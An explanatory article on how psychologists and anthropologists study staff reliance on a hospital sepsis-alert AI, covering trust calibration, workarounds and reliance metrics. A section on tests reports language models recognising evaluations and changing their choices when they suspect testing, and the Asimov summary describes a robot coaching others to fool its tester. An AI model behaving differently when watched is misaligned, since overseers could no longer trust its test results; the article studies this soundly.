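# Behavioural specialists in AI deployment: calibrating trust and dealing with staff workarounds

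## Who the specialists are and which problems they work on

Behavioural specialists in AI deployment are psychologists, anthropologists and people from related fields who study what staff do with an AI system once an organisation has deployed it. Some also study how the system itself behaves. The field is older than today's AI. Psychologists were studying pilots and their instruments in the 1940s, and anthropologists have worked inside computer companies since about 1980. The specialists' findings matter for safety because organisations usually rely on people to check an AI system, and these checks don't work if staff skip them or do them without paying attention.

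An imaginary hospital installs a system to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. The system calculates each patient's risk from their vital signs and laboratory results. When the risk passes a threshold, an alert appears on the nurse's screen with a two-sentence explanation written by a language model. The hospital requires a nurse to look at the patient and confirm the alert before it goes to the doctor on call.

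That rule is a formal control, meaning a written or built-in safeguard on an AI system, like access limits and logs. How well it works depends on the nurses' trust and on their reliance. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that the system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, whether the nurse follows the alert, checks it or sets it aside. Nurses' reliance often doesn't match their trust. A nurse who thinks poorly of the system may still confirm every alert, because confirming takes one click and dismissing takes a written reason. A colleague who admires it may dismiss an alert just after leaving the bedside.

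Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong. For example, a patient's pulse is fast after physiotherapy, the sepsis alert fires, the nurse confirms it, and the doctor starts antibiotics the patient doesn't need. Under-reliance is rejecting the system when it is right, as when a nurse dismisses the fifth alert of the night and the patient does have sepsis. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. Specialists use the term trust calibration for matching a person's trust to what the system can do in the situation at hand. More trust is not an aim in itself, because a hospital that simply urges its nurses to believe the alerts will probably get fewer missed cases but more needless antibiotics.

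### Work as written and work as done

A nurse who receives an alert is supposed to walk to the bed, examine the patient and then confirm or dismiss the alert. On a night shift, the nurse has six patients and is helping one to the bathroom when an alert arrives for another. By the time the nurse reaches the screen, there are four alerts. Two concern patients the nurse saw within the past hour, so the nurse confirms those from the desk, asks a colleague about the third and goes to look at the fourth. After a few weeks, whoever sits nearest the screen routinely confirms every alert, and the nurses look in on the patients when they can.

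Safety researchers call work as described on paper "work as imagined" and work as staff do it on the ward "work as done". A workaround is an informal practice that staff use to get a task done without following a formal control as designed. Carelessness is only one of many causes of workarounds.

A manager can't detect the habit from the hospital's log because it records the nurse's clicks. The four confirmations, each with a name and a time, look like perfect compliance, but they would be the same whether the nurse had examined all four patients or none of them.

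This also complicates claims about over-reliance. Suppose one of the four alerts was wrong and the nurse confirmed it. It appears in the data as a nurse following a wrong alert, whether the nurse read the explanation and found it convincing or clicked without reading it, just to clear the screen. A nurse persuaded by a bad explanation needs better information about when the system fails. That information won't help a ward where staff clear alerts unread, which may need fewer alerts, more staff or a different rule. Much of the specialists' work is finding out which of these situations an organisation has, and they approach this in different ways.

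### The two meanings of "robopsychologist"

Isaac Asimov coined the word "robopsychologist" for the stories he collected in *I, Robot* (1950), where Dr Susan Calvin, a robopsychologist at a robot manufacturer, works out why intelligent machines misbehave. In "Little Lost Robot", a robot with a weakened rule against letting humans come to harm hides among sixty-two other identical-looking robots, and Calvin has to test them all to find it. The robot guesses what her tests are for and coaches the others so that they all react alike.

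Academics today mostly use the word "robopsychology" for the study of people rather than machines. Martina Mara directs the LIT Robopsychology Lab at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, which opened in 2018. The lab studies how humans experience intelligent machines and behave towards them, including why a machine that seems too human strikes people as uncanny, what creates trust between people and robots at work, and how far a machine's predictability gives its users a sense of control. A hospital that advertised for a robopsychologist could therefore receive applications from two kinds of candidate with hardly any methods in common, one who would want access to the model and one who would want access to the nurses.

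### Giving a language model a personality test

Calvin's side of the work now has real practitioners, and the largest effort to make it scientific comes from the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave personality tests to 18 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Cambridge's business school announced it on 19 December 2025 in *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

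In a human personality test, people rate statements such as "I am the life of the party" on a scale, often from 1 to 5. The ratings add up to scores on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). The Cambridge and DeepMind team used two such questionnaires, one of 300 statements and one of 44, and added eleven tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

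The statistics used to judge a test's quality require many respondents, and a model is only one, so the team simulated more by varying the prompt. Each prompt combined a single statement with one of 50 short self-descriptions (one includes "I like to remodel homes"), one of five ways of introducing the statement and one of five ways of listing the possible answers. For each model, this gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated respondents and, with 419 statements, 523,750 responses. The team counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, and presented each statement separately so that no answer could influence the next.

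The team then checked reliability, meaning whether statements about the same trait get consistent answers. For convergent validity, they checked, for example, whether extraversion scores on the long questionnaire correlated with extraversion scores on the short one. For discriminant validity, they checked whether that correlation was clearly stronger than the correlations with other traits. For criterion validity, they looked for links that hold among humans, such as agreeable people scoring low on aggression.

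The results depended mostly on training. "Base" models, which have learned only to continue text, failed. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but about 0.8 for the chat version, which had been further trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model reached 0.90. The team could also raise or lower traits with prompts that combined 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models it tested this way, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. In the most capable models, the changes also showed in the social media posts they wrote.

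It is less clear what such a test measures. The prompts asked each model to answer as a described person would, so a good result shows that the model can keep up an assigned character over hundreds of questions, but not whether it has a character of its own when nobody assigns one. Gregory Serapio-García, the study's co-first author, warned in St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested for this by comparing models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, and reported a dissociation between the two.

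A sharper challenge came in June 2026 from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models a battery of personality and risk tests without assigning any character, and they separated what a model answers because of the statement from what it answers because of the scale. In their model, a respondent's answer to a statement is

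answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and b is a bias towards one end of the scale whatever the statement happens to be. The sign k is +1 for a forward statement ("I worry about things" for neuroticism) and −1 for a reversed one ("I keep my cool").

In a made-up example, a model is rather calm, with θ = 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 whose midpoint is 3, and it leans towards high numbers, with b = 1. It answers the forward statement with 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 and the reversed one with 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A tester who uses only forward statements concludes that the model has average neuroticism. A tester who uses only reversed statements, and flips the scale as the scoring requires, gets 1, the calmest score possible. A tester needs both kinds to separate the trait from the bias. Half the difference between the answers gives the trait's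 distance from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias.

Meyer and colleagues then compared the models with 20,993 people. People who agreed more strongly that they worry tended to agree less that they keep their cool, with a correlation of −0.82 between the two kinds of statement. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so a model that gave high numbers to one kind tended to give high numbers to the other. Five models gave the same number for every statement. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models and 9 to 16% of those between people. The commercial models, which were the most capable in the set, showed less bias than the freely downloadable ones but more than the average human.

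The two studies can both be right. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the character the model was asked to play and found that good models play it consistently. Meyer and colleagues tested models in their default state, because that is what users meet, and found that questionnaires designed for humans could detect little. They conclude that these questionnaires cannot establish a model's dispositions, not that models have none. The default state matters more to the hospital, so a supplier's personality profile is almost no evidence that its model is cautious.

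A more useful test of the hospital's model would examine the job it does. A specialist could run records of past patients with known outcomes through the system, change the calculated risk, the patient's age or a confident remark in a doctor's note, one at a time, and compare the explanations. If the system's explanations sound as sure when the risk is just over the threshold as when it is very high, they could lead nurses to rely on it too much, and the hospital can find that out before any nurse sees an alert. The test would not show how nurses interpret the explanations or whether they read them.

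### When the model suspects a test

Testing of this kind assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use, which there has been reason to doubt for some time. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. From five statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. As the batches grew from one statement to twenty, GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations towards a more likeable personality, more extraverted and less neurotic. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the top eighth. Presenting statements singly, as the Cambridge and DeepMind team did, removes the clue that builds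 up over a batch. It cannot remove every clue, since Salecha and colleagues got a similar shift from a single statement when they told the model what the survey was.

Later models consider far more often whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

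The figure covers one model in one test, and a model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. Some evidence suggests that this awareness does sometimes change behaviour. Anthropic has a procedure that reads a model's internal states during automated audits and scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It scored this as happening in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, both recent Anthropic models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) took these numbers from the company's documentation and objected that they omit the direction and size of the change in the models' choices, which is what a user most needs to know. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a good test result overstates how well the model behaves, or by how much.

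Testing doesn't affect how the hospital's system calculates the risk of sepsis, because that part is a formula over pulse and blood values. The language model that writes the explanations, however, might detect that it is being tested. Salecha and colleagues recommended comparing several kinds of evidence, the classic remedy in human testing. The hospital can do this by comparing the explanations from the test with those the system wrote on ordinary nights. If they differ in tone or in how much doubt they express, the explanations from ordinary nights are the better guide to how the system behaves in use.

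### Experiments with the nurses

People also change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, and psychologists have had much longer to design studies around this. They mainly use controlled experiments. The LIT Robopsychology Lab says it prefers research that tests cause and effect, both in the laboratory, where researchers can control conditions, and in the field, where the findings are more likely to hold for ordinary life. It also uses interviews and other qualitative methods in the early stages, before there is a clear hypothesis.

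Suppose the hospital wants to know whether nurses would catch more wrong alerts if the screen showed the risk as a percentage. The psychologist first collects past cases with known outcomes, including some wrong alerts, because over-reliance can only be observed when the system is wrong. The psychologist then randomly assigns nurses to the present screen or the new one. If nurses volunteered for the new screen, they might be the more careful ones, and their care could be mistaken for an effect of the percentage. Every nurse works through the same cases and confirms or dismisses each alert. If those with the new screen confirm fewer wrong alerts, and the difference is too large to be chance, the percentage caused it. The psychologist must also check the correct alerts, since a screen that made nurses dismiss everything would reduce the number of wrong alerts they confirmed too.

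Experiments show causes more clearly than any other method, but laboratory experiments are less realistic. The nurse has only one task, no patient is at risk, and wrong alerts are more frequent than on the ward, which may put everyone on guard. Testing the new screen on some real wards while others keep the old one avoids most of these problems, but nurses move between wards and talk to each other, and it can take days to learn whether an alert was right. In either setting, the psychologist learns only about the question they thought to ask. If nurses on the ward habitually confirm every alert from the desk, a comparison of two screens in which every nurse dutifully reads each case won't reveal that habit.

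### What experienced nurses know

Human-factors psychologists study the fit between people and the equipment they work with. During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. In an early success for the field, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat side by side and felt the same, and the remedy was to give them different shapes. When pilots or nurses make mistakes that a manager might put down to carelessness, human-factors psychologists still look first at the equipment and the task.

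One of their methods is cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for studying the thinking behind skilled work. In the critical decision method, a version developed by the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, the interviewer asks for one real incident, such as a night when a nurse realised that a patient was developing sepsis. The nurse tells the story once without interruption. The two then lay it out on a timeline and mark each point at which the nurse could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the nurse saw or heard, what they expected to happen next, and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as whether a first-year nurse would have noticed, or what would have changed if the patient's temperature had been normal. After a dozen such interviews, the analyst can draw up a table of the decisions, the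 cues that experienced nurses use to make them, and the mistakes that beginners make.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method to study this same illness in 1993. They interviewed nurses in intensive care for newborns, who often sensed an infection in a premature baby and put this down to intuition. When questioned, the nurses identified specific signs they had relied on, some of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

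For the hospital, such a table would show what a nurse can add to the alert: the patient's colour, a change in manner, a daughter who says her father is not himself. If the system has no access to any of this, the confirmation step has a real purpose, and a nurse who confirms from the desk defeats it. Designers could also use the table to decide what to put on the screen. The method's weakness is that it depends on what people can remember and are willing to tell. People tend to remember a tidier story once they know how it ended, and habits the nurse no longer notices may never come up. Interviews about memorable nights also reveal little about the dull ones, when most of the confirming takes place.

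### Anthropologists on the ward

Anthropologists learn what people do not report mainly through ethnography, the long observation of people in their own setting. Its use in studying intelligent machines goes back to Lucy Suchman. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the early 1980s, she filmed pairs of people trying to make copies on a machine with a computerised help system. The system inferred what they wanted from the few things it could detect, such as pressed buttons and opened covers, and had no access to their talk or their puzzled faces. When users made a mistake that looked like a correct step in some other procedure, the next instruction appeared as usual, and they took it as a sign that all was well. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued that people use a plan as one resource among others while they respond to what is in front of them, rather than executing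 it the way a computer runs a program. A hospital procedure is a plan in this sense, and on her account a gap between the procedure and what staff do on the ward is normal.

Diana Forsythe studied the builders in the same way. She spent years among developers of medical software and of expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. The developers would interview an expert in an office and treat the answers as the expertise, but they seldom watched the expert at work. She found that even software from a project to explain migraine to patients, which had anthropologists on the team, still mostly conveyed what doctors thought patients ought to know. She would ask the hospital's supplier whose picture of nursing went into the alert, and whether anyone had spent a night on a ward before forming it.

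Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, brought the method to self-driving cars. She and her colleagues observed how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians settle who goes first at a crossing. The traffic code has rules for this, but people also rely heavily on glances and small movements, so a car that followed only the code would confuse other road users.

In the hospital an anthropologist would use participant observation, which means taking part in the life of the ward while studying it. The anthropologist first agrees with managers and nurses on what managers will be told, because nurses who expect to be reported to their superiors will follow the official procedures while being observed. The anthropologist then spends weeks on the ward, including night and weekend shifts, following nurses, helping with small tasks, and taking brief notes that are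 written up in full the same day. The anthropologist asks nurses about their actions as they happen, with questions such as "Why did you confirm that one from here?" Later the anthropologist looks for patterns in the notes and for cases that don't fit them, then asks the nurses where the interpretation is wrong.

This method is the most likely to find the habit at the desk, because it doesn't depend on anyone having suspected it. It can also show that the nurse who clears the screen then sends a colleague to the two patients who worry her, an informal check that no procedure mentions. If the hospital banned the habit without knowing this, it might lose the better of its two safeguards. But the observer has seen only one ward and a few dozen people, some of whom were on their best behaviour for the first week, and other wards may do things differently. The hospital also can't use the notes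 to work out what share of wrong alerts its nurses confirm, because neither the nurse nor the anthropologist knows at the time which alerts are wrong.

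## Measuring whether people rely on an AI system when they should

To find out what share of wrong alerts its nurses confirm, the hospital needs cases where it knows whether the alert was right and a record of what the nurses decided. Most organisations have data that is easier to get, such as a survey of how much staff trust the system or a count of how often they accept its output. Neither shows whether staff rely on the system in the right cases. Researchers have developed better measures but have not yet agreed on one.

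### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In the 1980s, researchers found that people often followed clearly wrong advice from early computerised decision aids (recounted in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). Many later studies build on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes the fit between a person's trust and a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

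Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. Suppose the sepsis system is correct for 85% of patients. A nurse who expects that accuracy is well calibrated, one who expects 99% overtrusts the system, and one who expects 50% distrusts it.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of the system's capability. Suppose the 85% is an average. The system is right for 95% of patients on the medical wards, which have three-quarters of the beds, but only 55% on the surgical wards, where an operation can raise the pulse of a patient who has no infection. A nurse who works on both expects 86% on the medical wards and 82% on the surgical ones. The nurse's expectations are correct on average, but their resolution is poor, so the nurse will probably believe too many surgical alerts.

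Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A nurse who relies on the calculated risk but is wary of the sentences the language model writes has high functional specificity. A nurse with high temporal specificity trusts the system less at four in the morning, when the latest blood results are ten hours old, and trusts it more once new results arrive.

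Even trust that perfectly matches a system's capabilities does not guarantee appropriate reliance. In Lee and See's account, trust affects behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, someone who trusts a system may not have time to switch it on.

### Why surveys and acceptance rates mislead

A typical trust survey asks staff to rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" from 1 to 7. The answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

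A stronger correlation would not solve the problem, because people who follow advice more often may be following more of the bad advice. People who score high on complacency can also be better at catching failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%. An employer who had used the questionnaire to pick careful monitors would have picked the group that missed more failures.

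Acceptance rates at least measure behaviour, but they don't show whether the advice was right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ten cases. The AI is right in seven and wrong in three, and a person follows its advice in seven. If those are the seven cases where it is right, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person instead follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the right ones, the acceptance rate is still 70%, but only four decisions are correct.

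They also worked out what happens when a person cannot tell good advice from bad and so follows both equally often. For yes-or-no decisions, the expected accuracy is

final accuracy = A × q + (1 − A) × (1 − q)

where A is the share of advice the person follows and q is the AI's own accuracy. If both are 70%, the result is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, this person can never be expected to beat it, and the closest they can come is to follow everything. If nurses cannot recognise wrong alerts, telling them to dismiss more alerts will therefore make their decisions worse.

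### Recording a judgment before and after the advice

An acceptance rate also leaves out what the person would have decided alone. To measure this, researchers ask the person for a judgment, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final judgment.

At the hospital, a psychologist could give twenty nurses fifty records each, all from past patients whose outcomes are known. For each record, the nurse decides whether the patient has sepsis, then sees the system's answer and explanation and decides again. The psychologist compares both decisions and the system's answer with the known outcome. Some records should be from patients for whom the system raised no alert, because the lack of an alert can wrongly reassure a nurse. The nurses should get no feedback until the end, or they will learn during the test how reliable the system is.

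Suppose that before the nurses see the system's answers, nurse and system are both right in 620 of the 1,000 records, only the nurse is right in 80, only the system in 230, and neither in 70. Alone, the nurses are right in 70% of records and the system in 85%. After seeing the system's answers, the nurses switch to them in 184 of the 230 records where only the system was right, and keep their own in 24 of the 80 where only the nurse was right. They never change an answer that agrees with the system's.

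Researchers classify such results in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance. The traditional view, which ten of the studies used, compares only the AI's advice and the final decision with the truth. The appropriateness view, also used in ten, adds the person's first judgment and counts only the cases where it differed from the advice. The dominance view, used in two, asks whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed the decision. Applied to the nurses, the three views give these labels:

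| Nurse's first judgment, system's answer, nurse's final judgment | Records | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 620 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| right, right, wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right, wrong, right | 24 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
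| right, wrong, wrong | 56 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong, right, right | 184 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong, right, wrong | 46 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong, wrong, right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong, wrong, wrong | 70 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

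The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They left out the cases where person and AI agree because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. For the rest, they defined two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

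relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their own correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

The nurses' relative AI reliance is 184 ÷ 230 = 0.80 and their relative self-reliance is 24 ÷ 80 = 0.30. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Over-reliance rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define over-reliance the same way. On the traditional view, the nurses over-relied in 126 of the 150 records where the system was wrong, or 84%. But in 70 of those 126, the nurse had made the same mistake before seeing the system's answer. The appropriateness view excludes those 70, so the system misled the nurses in 56 of the remaining 80 records, or 70%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides those 56 by all 310 disagreements, which gives 18%.

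### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

After seeing the system's answers, the nurses are right in 620 + 184 + 24 = 828 records, or 82.8%. This is much better than the 70% they managed alone, but worse than the system's 85%. They kept their own correct answers in 24 records where the system was wrong, but they also stuck with wrong answers in 46 records where the system was right.

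For the nurses to improve on the system, the rescued records must outnumber the lost ones. Schemmer and colleagues express this as a condition, which holds if nothing changes where person and AI agree. With the nurses' numbers, it is

relative self-reliance × 80 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 230

If relative AI reliance stays at 0.80, the right-hand side is 46, and relative self-reliance must exceed 46 ÷ 80 = 0.575. The nurses would have to resist at least 47 of the 80 wrong answers, almost twice as many as they do.

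Raising one measure without lowering the other may be hard in practice. Nurses who have just heard a lecture on the system's mistakes may also keep their own answers more often when the system is right. If their relative AI reliance fell to 0.70, they would lose 69 records and need a relative self-reliance above 0.86.

The hospital therefore needs to know whether its nurses switch too often or switch in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two losses by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The nurses' numbers allow a rough version of this comparison. A perfect judge would switch only in the 230 records where the system alone was right, and would make 930 correct decisions. The nurses switch 240 times, only ten more than the perfect judge would. A judge who had to switch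 240 times but chose the best cases would still make 920 correct decisions. The nurses make 102 fewer correct decisions than the perfect judge, ten because of how often they switch and 92 because of which records they choose. They switch in 80% of the disagreements where the system is right and 70% of those where it is wrong. They can barely tell the two kinds of case apart, and general advice to be more sceptical won't help them do so.

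A perfect judge is a harsh standard, because some records may contain no clue that the system is wrong. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker is a fairer standard, but to use it the hospital must put a value on each outcome. Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, whereas a hospital would consider some worse than others. If the 24 rescued records were all infections the system had missed, and the 46 lost ones were all healthy patients whom the nurses wanted to treat, the hospital might accept 46 needless courses of antibiotics to catch the 24 infections. The psychologist should therefore report missed infections and false alarms separately.

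The test also can't grade individual nurses fairly, because each nurse sees only about four records in which only the nurse is right. Even the group's figure of 0.30 is subject to chance, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.40. The psychologist can add records with wrong answers and then apply the two rates to the ward's usual mix of cases, but the extra errors may put the nurses on guard, as in any laboratory experiment.

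### Why both measures are needed

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, with advice from an AI. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time. Half of the participants also saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference on the borderline of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 71.9% and 69.5%. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice but not spot bad advice.

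A trust survey alone would have missed this, because the average trust rating was almost the same without the highlighting (4.45 out of 7) as with it (4.40). Individuals who trusted the AI more did have higher relative AI reliance, but they also had lower relative self-reliance.

Other experiments have found a similar split. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only highlighted features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, however, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.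 Someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that the explanations had helped people catch errors.

Asking for a first judgment changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. On the ward, nurses see the alert first, so the test may exaggerate how well they resist wrong alerts. As a check, the psychologist could show some nurses the system's answer from the start and have others judge the same records without it. The unaided group's judgments give an estimate of what the first group would have decided alone, though only on average.

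Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or online workers, often on tasks outside their expertise. The measures can be used with nurses, but the typical results may not apply to them.

### When the truth arrives late or never

The test depends on patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. On the ward, a blood culture can take days, and a patient who recovers on antibiotics after a nurse confirms an alert may have had sepsis or may never have had an infection. When a nurse dismisses an alert, doctors may order fewer tests for that patient, so a hospital that scored only cases with test results would learn mainly about the alerts its nurses confirmed.

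The hospital can reduce both problems by storing every decision with the system's output. Two doctors can later review a random sample that includes dismissed alerts and patients without an alert. They should see the full medical record but not the system's answer or the nurse's decision, since either could sway them. Where the doctors disagree, the hospital can calculate its results twice, once with each doctor's verdicts. If the conclusion changes, the data are too uncertain to support it. The ward has no record of what nurses thought before they saw the system's output, so the review can measure only how often they followed right answers and overrode wrong ones. The hospital could also plant known errors among real cases, so that it already knows which answers are wrong, but this needs great care where patients are at risk.

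Some outputs have no correct answer to compare them with. For example, no blood test can show whether a language model's explanation is balanced or slanted. Raees and Papangelis point out that most measures of reliance assume that there is a fixed right answer and that the user either accepts or rejects the AI's output, and that text from generative AI often fits neither assumption. The hospital can still check narrower points, such as whether an explanation omits an abnormal result and whether the nurse notices the omission.

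The hospital can also record what nurses look at before they decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. A nurse who opens the blood results may still misjudge them, but if nobody opens them, the hospital has good reason to doubt that its nurses are checking the system.

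### After an update

Both measures describe how a group of people used one version of a system. Suppose the supplier improves the sepsis system's accuracy from 85% to 90%. On the same 1,000 records, both nurse and system are now right in 660, only the nurse in 40, only the system in 240, and neither in 60. If the nurses' measures stay at 0.80 and 0.30, their final accuracy rises to 86.4%, but this is 3.6 points below the system's, compared with 2.2 before. They keep their own wrong answer on 48 records where the system is right, and there are only 40 where they are right and the system is wrong. Even if they kept their own answer on all 40, they would do worse than the system alone unless they also accepted more of its right answers.

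As an AI system becomes more accurate, people have to be more selective about overruling it if they are to do better than the system alone. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that people can beat a system with 70% accuracy only if they follow more than 40% of its advice. At 90% accuracy, they must follow more than 80%.

An update can also change which cases the system gets wrong without changing its overall accuracy. The new version might stop raising false alerts after physiotherapy but start to miss sepsis in patients whose heart drugs keep their pulse slow. Nurses who had learned to distrust alerts after physiotherapy would now dismiss correct ones, and would not know to worry about the patients on heart drugs. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacks temporal specificity, because it still fits the old version.

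The supplier's overall accuracy figure would not reveal any of this. The hospital can keep a set of past records, run each new version on them before release, and list the cases where a right answer has become wrong. It can then tell the nurses about those cases and repeat the test with a few of them. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied reliance while a system's performance changes, so it is uncertain how quickly people adjust.

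### When the AI acts over many steps

Measurement is even harder with an AI agent, a system that takes actions rather than only giving advice. An agent might read the patient's record, order blood tests, request a bed in intensive care and message the doctor. The nurse has no single answer to accept or reject. The nurse could stop the agent, correct one step or let it continue, and a run that ends well may still include a dangerous step.

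Measures of reliance depend heavily on what is counted. If an agent takes twenty steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, about 18% of runs contain at least one error. A nurse who approved every step would have followed correct actions 99% of the time but missed every error. Errors in real runs are rarely independent. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record at step two, the eighteen steps that follow are probably wrong too, and the hospital should not count them as eighteen separate failures by the nurse.

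There is no standard measure for such work yet, but the hospital could adapt the existing ones. Experts would review recorded runs and mark the first wrong step and the last moment when someone could still prevent harm. Nurses would then work through the runs in a simulation, and the psychologist would report the share of faulty runs the nurses stopped in time and the share of sound runs they left alone. The simulation could also pause at a few important steps so that the nurse can say what should happen next before seeing the agent's choice. With this first judgment, the psychologist can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance at those steps. The pauses may make nurses more watchful, so some runs should have none.

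### Is trust the wrong target?

All of these measures treat a decision as good if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, October 2026) argues that researchers apply this idea to many decisions it doesn't fit. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly says, that path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker followed correct advice, but that is hardly enough to tell whether the decision was good.

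Benk and Sokol first argue that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Trust calibration covers whether the tool is trustworthy enough to make the choice, but not whether handing over the choice was a sensible strategy.

Benk and Sokol then argue that calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system, and a fixed set of goals and options. Decision theorists call problems that meet these conditions "small worlds". In a "large world", people don't know all the options or their possible consequences, and their goals may change as they think. The AI may even change those goals, and with them the standard for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol conclude that designers and researchers should also consider how people choose a strategy and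 how they define the problem.

The hiker example is weaker than it seems. Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's goals, and the hiker presumably wanted to arrive unhurt. A hiker whose trust had high functional specificity would have trusted the tool to compare distances and looked elsewhere for advice about storms. On this reading, the hiker's trust was badly calibrated. The example does expose a flaw in measurement, because a study that scored only whether the hiker followed correct advice about distance would have recorded a success.

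The argument is more convincing for decisions where better-calibrated trust would not help. A nurse with six patients has to choose whom to see first and what to leave undone. A doctor may have to decide with a family whether a dying patient would want intensive care. Even if nurses scored 1.0 on both measures for the question "Does this patient have sepsis?", these decisions would be just as difficult. People can reasonably disagree about the goals, so there is no list of right answers to score the decisions against.

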